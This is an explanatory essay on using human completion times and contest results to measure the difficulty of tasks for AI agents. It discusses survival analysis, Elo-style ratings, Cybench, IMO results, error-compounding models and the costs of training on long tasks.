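Suppose contestants must write a program that takes 200,000 numbers and determines, within two seconds, whether any two of them add up to a target. A beginner can write a program in a few minutes that checks every pair, but there are about 20 billion pairs, so it would run far past the limit. Someone who sorts the numbers first can write a program that finishes in a fraction of a second. The limit applies to the program's running time, but tightening it can turn a five-minute problem into an hour's work for the contestant, because it rules out the obvious solution.

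Researchers who leave out a contest's limit on program running time can overestimate what an AI system can do. On AlphaCode's hardest test problems, some programs that passed the available tests used methods too slow for the real contest. DeepMind put the rate of these "slow positives" at 46%.

Other researchers have used running time as a sign of difficulty in its own right. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) proposes a difficulty score for exam problems, based on how a group of AI models does on them:

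difficulty = 0.6 × (share of models that fail) + 0.2 × (average attempts ÷ 5) + 0.2 × (running time ÷ time limit)

The last two fractions are capped at 1 and are calculated only from the models that pass. If 6 of 10 models fail a problem, and the other 4 need two attempts on average and write programs that use half the permitted time, the score is 0.36 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.54. The time in the formula is the programs' running time, and no person was timed, so the score can't replace a human completion time.

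### Order, dead ends and the fastest team

Contestants choose which problem to work on, and they often leave one and come back to it. Suppose Mei solves problem B at minute 25, D at minute 60 and C at minute 100. Subtracting each time from the next gives 35 minutes for D and 40 for C, so the two seem to take about equally long. But if Mei spent the first 20 of those 35 minutes stuck on C, then D took 15 minutes and C took 60. The organisers' records don't show this. Times for a team of three are even harder to interpret, because its members may be working on different problems at once.

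Problem order also affects which contestants reach a problem. Codeforces sometimes sets the same problem in two divisions, late in the easier contest and early in the harder one. The problem tends to look more difficult in the easier division's results, partly because those contestants reach it with less time left. In a qualifying round, strong contestants may stop once they have enough points to advance, which makes the problems they skip look harder than they are.

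First solve times are less affected by the order in which teams attempt problems, since in a large contest some team will probably start on each problem straight away. But they depend on how many teams entered. Suppose a problem takes the typical team four hours, every team works on it from the start, and the teams' times vary as much as those of METR's baseliners (a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural logarithms).

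| Teams | Typical first solve time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 75 minutes |
| 100 | 35 minutes |
| 1,000 | 20 minutes |

The problem is the same in every row, but its first solve time is nearly two doublings shorter in a contest with 1,000 teams than in one with 10. Contest entrants probably vary more than METR's baseliners, who were all hired professionals, so the real effect could be larger.

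### How to use the unsolved cases

When a contest ends, many contestants haven't solved the harder problems, so their solve times are censored, like those of METR's baseliners who gave up. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, can account for these cases.

In an invented example, ten people work on one problem in a three-hour contest. Five solve it, after 20, 40, 60, 90 and 150 minutes. Two give up after 50 minutes and move to another problem. Three are still working when the contest ends. METR would rate the problem at 58 minutes, the geometric mean of the five successful times.

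The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the most common method in survival analysis. Each time someone succeeds, it calculates the share of people still working who did not. Multiplying these shares together up to a given time gives the estimated proportion of people who would not have finished by then.

| Minute | Still working | Solved it | Estimated share unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
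| 40 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 60 | 6 | 1 | 67% |
| 90 | 5 | 1 | 53% |
| 150 | 4 | 1 | 40% |

At minute 60, for example, six people were still working and one of them succeeded, so the share falls to five-sixths of 80%, or 67%. The calculation includes the two who gave up at minutes 20 and 40, when they were still working, but not after minute 50. The estimated share falls below half at minute 150, so the median solve time is 150 minutes, more than two and a half times METR's rating.

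The method assumes that people who leave would have succeeded at the same rate as those who stay. This is doubtful in a contest, because people usually move on when they are stuck. If neither of the two who left would have solved the problem by the end, half the group would have been unfinished after three hours. The median would then lie between 150 minutes and the sixth-fastest time, which nobody observed. METR had a similar worry when it decided against using its baseliners' failures. The three people who ran out of time are less of a problem, because they didn't choose to stop.

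### How AtCoder's users estimate difficulty

AtCoder's users have built their own tools for rating problems. The best known is the website AtCoder Problems, which shows each user their chance of solving a problem and a typical solve time.

The site estimates a problem's difficulty from which contestants solved it. Every contestant has a rating, similar to a chess rating, based on past results. According to a Codeforces user's translation of the Japanese explanation, each contestant's result on each problem in a live contest is one data point, and a logistic regression predicts from the contestant's rating whether they solved the problem. The problem's difficulty is the rating at which the predicted chance of solving it is 50%.

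Codeforces defines difficulty the same way, as *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) explains, using the Elo formula from chess:

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − rating)/400))

A contestant rated 1600 has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 1600, a 91% chance on one rated 1200 and a 9% chance on one rated 2000. This rating model is item response theory with a different scale. In *Using Item Response Theory to Rate (not only) Programmers*, Forišek (2009) applied that theory to programming contests to compare the difficulty of tasks from different past contests.

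These difficulty estimates do not use solve times. Solving a problem in the third minute counts the same as solving it in the last, and everyone who doesn't solve it counts as a failure. This avoids censoring, but it makes difficulty depend on contest length, since more people would solve the same problem with another hour. A browser script for AtCoder, Greasy Fork's *atcoder-standings-difficulty-analyzer*, estimates difficulty from the standings and shows how the estimate has changed.

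AtCoder Problems calculates the typical solve time separately, with a simple regression of solve time on rating. Only people who solved the problem have a solve time, so for a hard problem the regression includes only the unusually quick low-rated contestants. If most people rated 800 would need three hours and the contest lasts 100 minutes, the data include only those who solved it within 100 minutes. The predicted times for weaker contestants are therefore probably too short. A survival model would correct some of this bias.

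A problem's rating also depends on who entered the contest. A user complained in the Codeforces post *Setting problem difficulties* about a problem rated 2600 from a contest for lower-rated members. Contestants rated 2600 should have had about a 50% chance of solving it, but those who took part unofficially solved every problem in the contest in about an hour. The formula had presumably extrapolated the rating from the results of much weaker contestants.

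AI researchers have adopted these labels. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), a collection of problems for studying easy-to-hard generalization, estimates the difficulty of contest maths problems with item response theory and that of Codeforces problems with a refined version of Elo. Each estimate comes with an uncertainty, which METR's human times don't have. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses the ratings of contest problems to estimate a rating for a language model. This is METR's calculation with contest ratings in place of the logarithm of human time. The calculation also assumes in advance that extreme ratings are unlikely, because otherwise a model that solved every problem would have an infinite rating.

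Like other item response scores, these ratings have no outside unit, so a rating of 2000 shows only how someone compares with the other members of a website.

### Cybench and the 11-minute ceiling

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest use of contest times to grade AI systems. It collects 40 tasks from four professional-level capture-the-flag contests and labels each with its first solve time. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, or about nine and a half doublings.

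Other collections of security tasks rated difficulty by the points that organisers assign before a contest, which are guesses. Zhang and colleagues wanted a label based on what competitors did, but they warned that first solve times from different contests are hard to compare.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each inside an agent that could run commands on a Linux machine. The best model solved 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%). Of the tasks that the fastest team solved in 11 minutes or less, 73% were solved by at least one model. No model solved a task that took the fastest team longer. The researchers concluded that first solve time, the time the fastest team took, is a strong indicator of difficulty for agents.

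The order of the tasks is good evidence for that conclusion, but the sharp cut-off may be partly due to the test's limits. Each agent could take only 15 steps and could remember only the instructions and the last three steps. A task that takes an expert team hours may well need more than 15 commands, so some agents may have run out of steps regardless of their ability. When Zhang and colleagues split each task into smaller questions, with up to five steps for each, agents solved tasks with longer first solve times. GPT-4o solved one of 52 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a better terminal and the best of three attempts counted, solved one of 2 hours and 3 minutes. However, the smaller questions also gave the agents hints that the human teams never had.

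No model solved the hardest task, Robust CBC, even after being told which kind of attack to use. Solving it takes several separate ideas about cryptography.

The 11 minutes can't be read as a time horizon on METR's scale either, because it is the time of the fastest of many teams, some of which had several people working together. With 100 teams and the spread of times used in the table above, a first solve time of 11 minutes corresponds to about 75 minutes for a typical team. AI systems have improved so much since 2024 that the 11-minute ceiling is out of date.

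### From school problems to the Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold medal standard on that year's IMO problems. Its researcher Alexander Wei described the achievement as progress to problems that take humans longer to solve. His thread, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, gives the approximate time each kind of problem takes "top humans".

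| Test | Kind of problem | Wei's time | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 0.1 minutes | A number |
| MATH | High school contest problems | 1 minute | A number or short expression |
| AIME | Harder contest problems | 10 minutes | A whole number from 0 to 999 |
| IMO | Olympiad problems | 100 minutes | A written proof |

The figures mix an estimate of how long people take with the time that exams allow per problem. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, Wei explained that someone very good at maths reads and solves a grade-school problem in a second or two, while for the AIME and the IMO he divided the length of the exam by the number of problems.

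The ladder spans a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. Wei said that researchers were still thinking mostly about grade-school problems a year and a half to two years earlier. That would mean a doubling every 55 to 73 days, two to four times as fast as METR's trends at the time. The estimate is rough because it relies on when laboratories used each test rather than when a model first solved half of it.

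Noam Brown, who worked on the same project, described the sequence of tests in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. His list also includes the USAMO, the American national Olympiad, after the AIME. The USAMO and the IMO both allow four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days, so a scale based on the time allowed rates the two contests as equally difficult.

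Like METR's horizons, these times measure how long people take, and the AI systems' own times are quite different. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI statement that o1 thought for seconds and the Olympiad model for hours. A year earlier, according to The Straits Times, Google's system solved four of the six problems but took two to three days.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes the internal test behind OpenAI's 2025 result. The model worked under exam conditions without tools or internet access, and three former IMO medallists graded its proofs. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, as did Google DeepMind's system that year. The problem both systems missed had the same 90-minute allowance as the others, but very few human contestants solved it, so the contestants' scores would have predicted the systems' failure better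 than the time allowance.

### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), each said their AI model had scored 42 out of 42 on that year's IMO. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits Xiaohongshu with the first perfect score by an AI model. According to The Straits Times, the companies got the problems only after the human contestants had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said it allowed no human help and the IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

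An American investor, Deedy Das, then reported perfect scores for four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. That evidence is weaker because, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), Das ran the test himself and AI agents based on Claude graded the solutions, whereas the Huawei and Xiaohongshu solutions went through the official process.

If the claims hold up, the top of Wei's ladder no longer separates the best systems. METR's suite has the same weakness, but unlike that suite, the ladder can't be extended by paying more people to set baselines on longer problems, because a contest problem has to be solvable in an afternoon.

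### Olympiad problems and five-minute jobs

AI systems that can solve 100-minute Olympiad problems still fail at practical jobs that take people a few minutes. The models in METR's 2025 study almost never wrote acceptable code comments, which a maintainer could write in five minutes, and OpenAI's figures for October 2026 imply that its agents fail about one in five 15-minute requests. If human time measured the same difficulty in every kind of task, systems that can solve the Olympiad problems should have found these jobs easy.

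Some of the contradiction disappears when we consider who is being timed. The maintainer already knew the code, and METR's newcomer took about as long on the same comments as an Olympiad competitor takes on a problem. The Olympiad's 90 minutes are for teenagers who have trained for years, and most professional programmers would not solve the problem in a week. A model can learn from the textbooks and past papers that competitors use to prepare, but what the maintainer knows about the code is mostly not written down.

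Contest problems also differ from agents' tasks in what the solver has to find out. An IMO problem is a few sentences long and contains everything needed to solve it, and the organisers have checked that a solution exists. An agent working on a researcher's request may have to find the right file, guess what the researcher meant, or discover that the request is impossible.

Ease of checking explains AI progress on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number, better than progress on the IMO. Companies may be able to train more effectively on maths because a computer can check it more easily, but Wei stressed that Olympiad solutions run to several pages and are hard to verify.

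The ladder of tests supports a narrower claim, that within contest maths AI systems mastered the tests in order of human completion time. But time may not be the reason. Each test also requires more knowledge and a more elaborate answer than the one before, and a larger share of people fail it, so ranking the tests by any of these would have predicted the same order. Time and difficulty diverge when a problem has a short solution that is hard to find.

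## Does a task take long because it has many steps or because it needs an insight?

Two jobs could each take a skilled person eight hours on average. In one, a clerk copies 480 invoices into a ledger at one a minute, keeping a running balance. In the other, a mathematician looks for the one idea that makes a proof work, then writes it down in a few minutes. Both jobs are at the same point on a scale of human time, but they differ in step hardness, meaning how difficult the individual steps are, regardless of how many there are. An AI system could fail at the two jobs for quite different reasons.

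### 480 routine steps

Suppose a job has 480 entries, and one wrong entry makes the final balance wrong. If an agent gets each entry right with probability p, its chance of getting all 480 right is p^480. At 99.9% accuracy per entry, it finishes the job correctly about 62% of the time, and at 99%, less than 1% of the time. It needs about 99.86% accuracy per entry to have an even chance.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this around to get the number of steps at which an agent's success falls to a chosen rate s:

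number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

If an agent must get every step right, it has a 50% chance of completing a job of 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 steps at 99.5% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of job the agent can do. On a benchmark of short questions, the improvement from 99% to 99.5% would raise the score by only half a percentage point. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow while the length of job agents can do grows exponentially.

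The formula assumes that the agent never fixes its mistakes. If it fixes a share of them, only the rest can make it fail. The table gives its chance of completing all 480 entries.

| Accuracy per entry | No errors fixed | Half fixed | 90% fixed | 99% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.8% | 9% | 62% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 62% | 79% | 95% | 99.5% |

An agent that fixes nine out of ten of its errors does about as well as one that makes a tenth as many. Repairs take extra steps, but not many if the agent notices its mistakes quickly. The 99% agent makes about five errors in 480 entries. If each takes ten steps to undo, the job grows to about 530 steps, and the chance of finishing with no unfixed errors falls from 62% to 59%. Repairs take far more steps when the agent discovers at entry 400 that the balance has been wrong since entry 20.

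### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its 50% horizon is then its half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. METR's formula, with the slope of 0.86 used in earlier examples, gives 23% for four-hour tasks.

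The half-life helps explain why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. The model also implies that sixty minutes of work carries the same risk of failure whether it is one long task or six ten-minute ones.

Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon is about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, since a system with an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches of work has a 51% chance of completing all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and Ord thought this difference from his prediction was within the margin of error. Noise is a weaker explanation because the other systems' 80% horizons were also shorter than predicted, although a quirk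 of the tasks could have affected all of them.

An 80% horizon shorter than predicted means that agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant rate allows. Ord accepted this in his February 2026 post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. That curve has an extra number, k, that describes how the failure rate changes with length:

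P(success) = e^−(t/s)^k

Here t is the task's human time and s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Ord reports that k was below 1 for every system and usually around 0.6. A ratio of four to six between the horizons corresponds to a k of about 0.8 to 0.6.

For METR's human baseliners, k was lower still, at 0.37. In his 2025 paper, Ord had already noticed that people do better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. They succeeded half the time at an hour and a half, which at a constant rate would imply 6% at six hours and 0.4% at twelve, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord gives 6% for twelve hours, which is too high for his own model.) People may be better at repairing their mistakes. The curve also mixes people of different ability, which alone would make it fall more slowly.

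The choice of curve matters most where there is the least data. The curve with k fits METR's results about as well as METR's own formula, but Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons 20 times shorter.

### What a falling failure rate can hide

An agent's failure rate might fall as a task goes on, perhaps because early decisions are the riskiest. The same pattern could appear if some tasks are riskier per minute than others. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. Averaged over all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 45 minutes and its 80% horizon is 10 minutes, a ratio of 4.5, which is in the middle of METR's range. The failure rate per minute appears to fall with task length because most of the successes on long tasks come from the tasks with the four-hour half-life.

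Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that it holds whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's curve could then come entirely from tasks with constant failure rates, or from tasks on which the agent becomes more likely to fail as it goes on. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the three explanations, because they all produce exactly the same curve.

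Repeated attempts at a task help when an agent fails through random slips, but not when it lacks an ability the task requires. Suppose an agent processes each invoice correctly 99.86% of the time. It will complete about half of all 480-invoice jobs, and if it tries each job four times, it will succeed at least once on 94% of them. Now suppose another agent never slips but can't read the format of about one invoice in 700. It will also complete about half the jobs, because about half contain no such invoice, but it will fail the others every time it tries them.

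Two agents can have the same half-life even if one fails because it makes slips and the other because it meets roadblocks it can't get past. On METR's two-hour tasks, GPT-5 mostly either succeeds at a given task on every attempt or fails on every attempt, which looks more like the result of roadblocks.

Zhao found a way to measure where a system lies between the two. If an agent fails at a constant rate, doing a one-hour task twice is as risky as doing one two-hour task of the same kind. The agent should therefore pass both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as it passes a single attempt at a two-hour task, a difference in length of one doubling. If it failed only because of roadblocks, the second attempt would always have the same result as the first, and the difference would be zero. In METR's data, the typical difference for the strongest systems was 0.39 doublings on the original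 tasks and 0.52 on the January 2026 tasks.

If agents became safer during a task, the difference would be above one, but it was not clearly above one for any system. For the five strongest systems on the original tasks, it was clearly below one, even when Zhao compared only attempts made at different times. The evidence is weaker on the newer tasks, where the difference was clearly below one for three of the five systems that allowed the same comparison. When Zhao used only the newer tasks that METR had timed people on, it was clearly below one for none of ten systems. The method also assumes that long tasks contain the same mix of easy and hard kinds as short ones.

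A difference below one could mean that errors pile up as an agent works, or equally that tasks get harder for AI systems faster than they get longer for people. METR's data can't be used to tell which, because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Zhao suggests giving agents the first quarter, the first half and the whole of the same task, several times each.

### Searching for one idea

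The simplest model of the proof job is a search that has the same chance of success in every hour and takes eight hours on average. The mathematics is again that of radioactive decay, but the event is finding the idea instead of failing. Hours already spent don't change the chance of success, so a mathematician who has searched for four hours without finding the idea still has eight hours ahead of her on average, while a clerk four hours into an eight-hour job of copying invoices has four hours left.

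Completion times also vary by very different amounts for the two tasks. If each invoice takes one minute on average, with a standard deviation of one minute, quick and slow invoices largely cancel out over the day, and the standard deviation for all 480 is only √480, or about 22 minutes. For a search, the standard deviation equals the mean.

| | Invoice job | Proof job |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8 hours | 8 hours |
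| Standard deviation | 22 minutes | 8 hours |
| Fastest tenth of people finish within | 7 hours 32 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Slowest tenth need more than | 8 hours 28 minutes | 18 hours 25 minutes |
| Expected time left after 4 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |

If a task needs four ideas one after another, averaging two hours each, its completion time has a standard deviation of four hours. Dividing the mean completion time by the standard deviation and squaring the result gives a rough count of the separate steps or ideas a task needs. An evaluator with completion times from enough people could use this count to distinguish a task with many steps from one that requires searching for an insight.

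METR's procedure makes the proof job look much shorter than the invoice job. If METR stops paying after eight hours, 63% of searchers have found the idea by then, and the geometric mean of their times is about 2 hours 15 minutes. The clerks who finish within eight hours average about 7 hours 40 minutes. The two jobs would then be nearly two doublings apart on METR's scale, and a system that can't find the idea would appear to fail at a two-hour task.

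### Why the spread of times is hard to read

Differences in how fast people work also spread out the times. The standard deviation of the logarithm of completion time is 1.28 for the proof job and 0.05 for the invoice job. Among METR's successful baselines it is 0.78, about what a task would give if it needed two ideas in a row. But routine work would produce the same figure if the baseliners' speeds alone varied that much. METR also leaves out the people who failed, which can narrow the spread because they would often have been the slowest to find the idea.

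Timing the same people on several tasks would separate differences in speed from other causes of variation, because an evaluator could then estimate each person's speed, as test designers do. If Ben finishes well before Ana on one task and well after her on the next, their times depend on something other than speed. The cause could be luck in the search, or Ben may have learned the trick in a previous job. Timing him on the same task again wouldn't show which, because he now knows the answer. AI agents are easier to test because an evaluator can start each attempt from scratch and see whether the number of steps varies as much as expected from a search.

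### Splitting, hints and checks along the way

Ten people can't speed up the invoice job if each entry depends on the balance before it. If ten mathematicians searched independently, the first to find the idea would take 48 minutes on average, a tenth of the time one would need alone. But ten people could speed up the invoice job just as much if the invoices were independent, so adding people is a better test of whether a task has steps that must be done in order than of whether it needs an insight. Real mathematicians would gain less than tenfold because they tend to try the same obvious ideas first.

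A one-sentence hint separates the two jobs more clearly. The right idea cuts the proof from eight hours to a few minutes, but no sentence saves the clerk more than a little time. The hint has to be short because a complete plan would shorten almost any task. The test also works only if the task needs a single idea, which may be why a hint didn't help any model with Cybench's hardest task.

An evaluator can also check routine work partway through. After 240 invoices, there are 240 entries to check, whereas a mathematician who has ruled out a dozen approaches may be no closer to the proof. This makes routine work much easier to delegate. Suppose a supervisor checks the 99% agent's ledger every 60 entries and makes it redo any block that contains an error. Each block is right 55% of the time, so the agent does about 880 entries on average instead of 480. It will eventually finish a correct ledger,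 whereas without the checks it would have less than a 1% chance of doing so.

### Experiments on long runs of simple steps

Sinha and colleagues built a task similar to the invoice job. They gave a model a dictionary that assigns each five-letter word a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the model had the dictionary and the instructions, it didn't need to recall facts or make plans.

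The models in this experiment had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all of them got the first step right, but their totals soon went wrong. Within 15 turns, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With a clean record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models made more errors as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, and bigger models were no less affected. For models trained to reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

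The team then gave the leading models of 2025 all the words at once and looked for the longest list the models could add up with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

GPT-5's result implies about 99.99% accuracy per word, enough to complete a 480-step job 95% of the time. If a person needed ten seconds to look up and add each number, 2,176 words would take six hours. METR's estimates of GPT-5's 50% horizon were between two and four hours, so on this kind of work GPT-5 could handle a longer job more reliably. The comparison somewhat overstates GPT-5's ability, because the task had no wrong approaches to try and, as Sinha and colleagues point out, a model could in theory add up parts of the list in parallel.

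Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older and smaller models on four artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps. One task was to track several account balances, and another was to follow a chain of links, opening each link to find the next. Constant accuracy per step fit the results better than a sudden drop or a straight-line decline in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

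The results on the chain of links don't fit a constant success rate per link well. Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of 4 links, 87% of chains of 8 and 13% of chains of 16. A constant rate that gives 87% at 8 links would give 76% at 16. Each of these percentages appears to come from only about 15 attempts, but a fall that large is unlikely to be chance. Across the longer runs in the study, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error.

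Mittal also shortened the history the models could see, which made them fail faster, whereas Sinha and colleagues had found that removing earlier turns helped. The two results may be compatible if the effect depends on whether the deleted text contained old mistakes or notes the model still needed. These experiments cover errors in carrying out a known procedure, so they don't show how agents would do on the proof job.

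### How agents handle their own mistakes

Kwa and colleagues sorted failures by GPT-4 and o1 into categories, and more than half were cases of looping or giving up early. These failures came at least as much from not fixing errors as from making them. However, each attempt got only one label, so an attempt in which the agent made a reasoning mistake and then looped was counted in just one category.

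The transcripts show how agents got better at recovering from errors. In one debugging task, a GPT-4 Turbo agent put a backslash in the wrong place in a Python file and gave up after many attempts to correct it. On a similar task, a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place and failed several times to repair the file with an editing command, but recovered by rewriting the whole file.

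Recovering from a mistake is harder without clear feedback, as in two of METR's hardest tasks for their length. In these tasks, the agent had to work out a hidden function and was penalized for every query. They resemble the proof job, with an added limit on the number of guesses. Agents also guessed when they didn't need to. On one task, they knew that a file documented the interface they had to use, but they typically made up commands and read the file only after an error.

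### Learning a codebase and waiting for a computation

Many long tasks combine steps and insight. A newcomer who takes 81 minutes to fix a bug that a maintainer could fix in five spends most of that time learning how the code works. This involves many easy steps, and a supervisor could check the work partway through. But a hint from the maintainer, such as the name of the faulty file, might save most of the time, as it would in a search. The newcomer will also fix the next bug faster because they already know the code, whereas an agent that starts every task with an empty memory has to learn it again each time.

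Waiting adds human time without adding steps. If a programmer spends two hours setting up an experiment and six hours waiting for the result, an evaluator who counts all eight hours rates the task as four times as long as the work it contains. METR's machine learning problems probably include some of this waiting, since people have to train models to see whether their changes helped.

Waiting also makes a search longer. Suppose a researcher needs 20 guesses on average to find the setting that makes a model train properly. The search takes 20 minutes if each test takes a minute, and 20 hours if each takes an hour. That is nearly six doublings longer, although the setting is no harder to guess.

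## Do systems trained on short tasks succeed on long ones?

If a long task is a chain of easy steps, a system that can do each step should need little extra training to do the whole chain. Developers would like this to be true, because training directly on long tasks is slow and often teaches the system very little.

### Why training on long tasks is expensive

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. The adjusted model then makes new attempts. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports the computation used in one such run on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. Each adjustment used 2,880 attempts (32 at each of 90 tasks), and the full run consisted of 90 adjustments and took 42 hours on 64 graphics processors.

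Each adjustment took 28 minutes. If the agent ran for eight hours on every attempt, the same 90 adjustments would take at least 30 days, however many processors were used, because each round of attempts has to finish before the next can start. Some tasks in *KLong* (2026) take an agent more than 12 hours of running time, which made training on complete attempts infeasible. *KLong* instead cut attempts off at a time limit and raised the limit in stages.

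Long tasks also provide less feedback for training. A pass or fail at the end doesn't show which of several hundred actions were good. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) adds that training compares attempts at the same task, so a group of attempts that all fail or all pass has no effect. If each attempt has a chance q of passing, this happens to a group of eight with probability q^8 + (1 − q)^8. That is 43% when q is 10% and 66% when q is 5%.

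The table applies their formula to an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and never fixes a mistake.

| Steps in the task | Chance that an attempt passes | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | 35% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 89% |
| 80 | 0.02% | 99.8% |

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a simplified setting in which a model must complete a chain of steps. With a reward only at the end, the number of attempts needed for a useful adjustment to the model grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If training starts with short chains and moves to longer ones only when the model has mastered them, the number of attempts grows in proportion to the length.

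Developers can reduce these costs without relying on short tasks. Mehta and colleagues gave partial credit, so an attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements scored 0.25. *Tev* (2026) introduces 1,170 training tasks that reward partial progress. *SPROUT* (2026) saves the agent's work after every turn and starts new attempts from the saved points. This cut the time per training step by 39.5% and raised scores on three long coding benchmarks by 13.9 points over the standard method. But someone still has to write the long tasks and a program to check them, so developers want to know how far training on short tasks can go.

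### Longer versions of one procedure

Researchers first studied this question under the name "length generalization", using procedures such as adding two numbers. They train a model on short inputs and test it on longer ones that need the same method, measuring length in digits or steps.

Early results were poor. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) found that models with up to about 100 billion parameters, fine-tuned (trained further) on short problems, failed on longer ones. They tended to learn patterns that worked only at the lengths they had seen. For example, a model trained only to add numbers of up to eight digits might learn a separate rule for each of the eight positions and have none for the ninth.

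The 2022 study found that models fine-tuned to write out intermediate steps, on what researchers call a scratchpad, still failed to generalize to longer problems. Showing a model a few worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, helped far more. A scratchpad should help because it turns a long problem into many short ones. Take parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. For 1011, a model can write "odd, odd, even, odd", one answer per digit. Each answer depends only on the previous answer and the next digit, however long the string is.

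The format of the scratchpad affects how well models generalize to longer problems. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) used an "inductive" scratchpad, in which each written state leads to the next by the same rule. Models trained this way on parity problems of up to 30 digits solved problems of 55 digits, while most earlier methods had managed only five or ten extra digits. For addition, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes work showing that models generalize better if they write the answer in reverse, starting with the units, as people do on paper because each carry moves to the left.

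Reasoning models now routinely write out their steps, and GPT-5 could add up a list of over 2,000 numbers. But the old failure can still appear in small models. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on four-step workflows, such as filtering a table and then sorting the result. They used examples of correct actions, not reinforcement learning. At each step, the model received every table produced so far and two possible actions, one of them correct.

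| Steps in the test | All tables visible | Only the table needed next visible |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 of 20 | Not reported |
| 8 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 16 | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

From the fifth step of a 16-step workflow onwards, the model's accuracy was 50%, about chance level, when all the tables were visible and 98% when only the relevant table was. The model had learned the steps but couldn't apply them when it had to look through more tables than it had seen in training. The shorter view also made the choice easier, because the evaluator used the correct action to decide which table to show.

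Training on 16-step workflows mostly solved the problem, with 17 successes in 20 when all tables were visible. A model with 27 billion parameters completed 16 of 20 without training on these workflows. A model's failure to generalize to longer workflows may therefore depend more on its size and what it has to read than on the procedure itself.

### Chaining easy problems

Developers have plenty of short problems with known answers, so several teams have joined them into long ones. Motwani and colleagues used grade-school word problems from GSM8K. In one example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, which makes $10. A wallet costs ten times that, and the model has to find how much more its buyer needs after some savings and gifts. The answer is $5, and the last problem uses that 5 as the number of pages in a letter. The model then has to find how many pages the writer sends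 in a year. It gets a reward only if the final answer, 1,040, is right.

A model with 3 billion parameters was trained by reinforcement learning, first on single problems and then on chains that grew by one problem at each stage, up to five. The table shows the percentage of chains that the model got right after each stage. "Length" is the number of problems in a chain.

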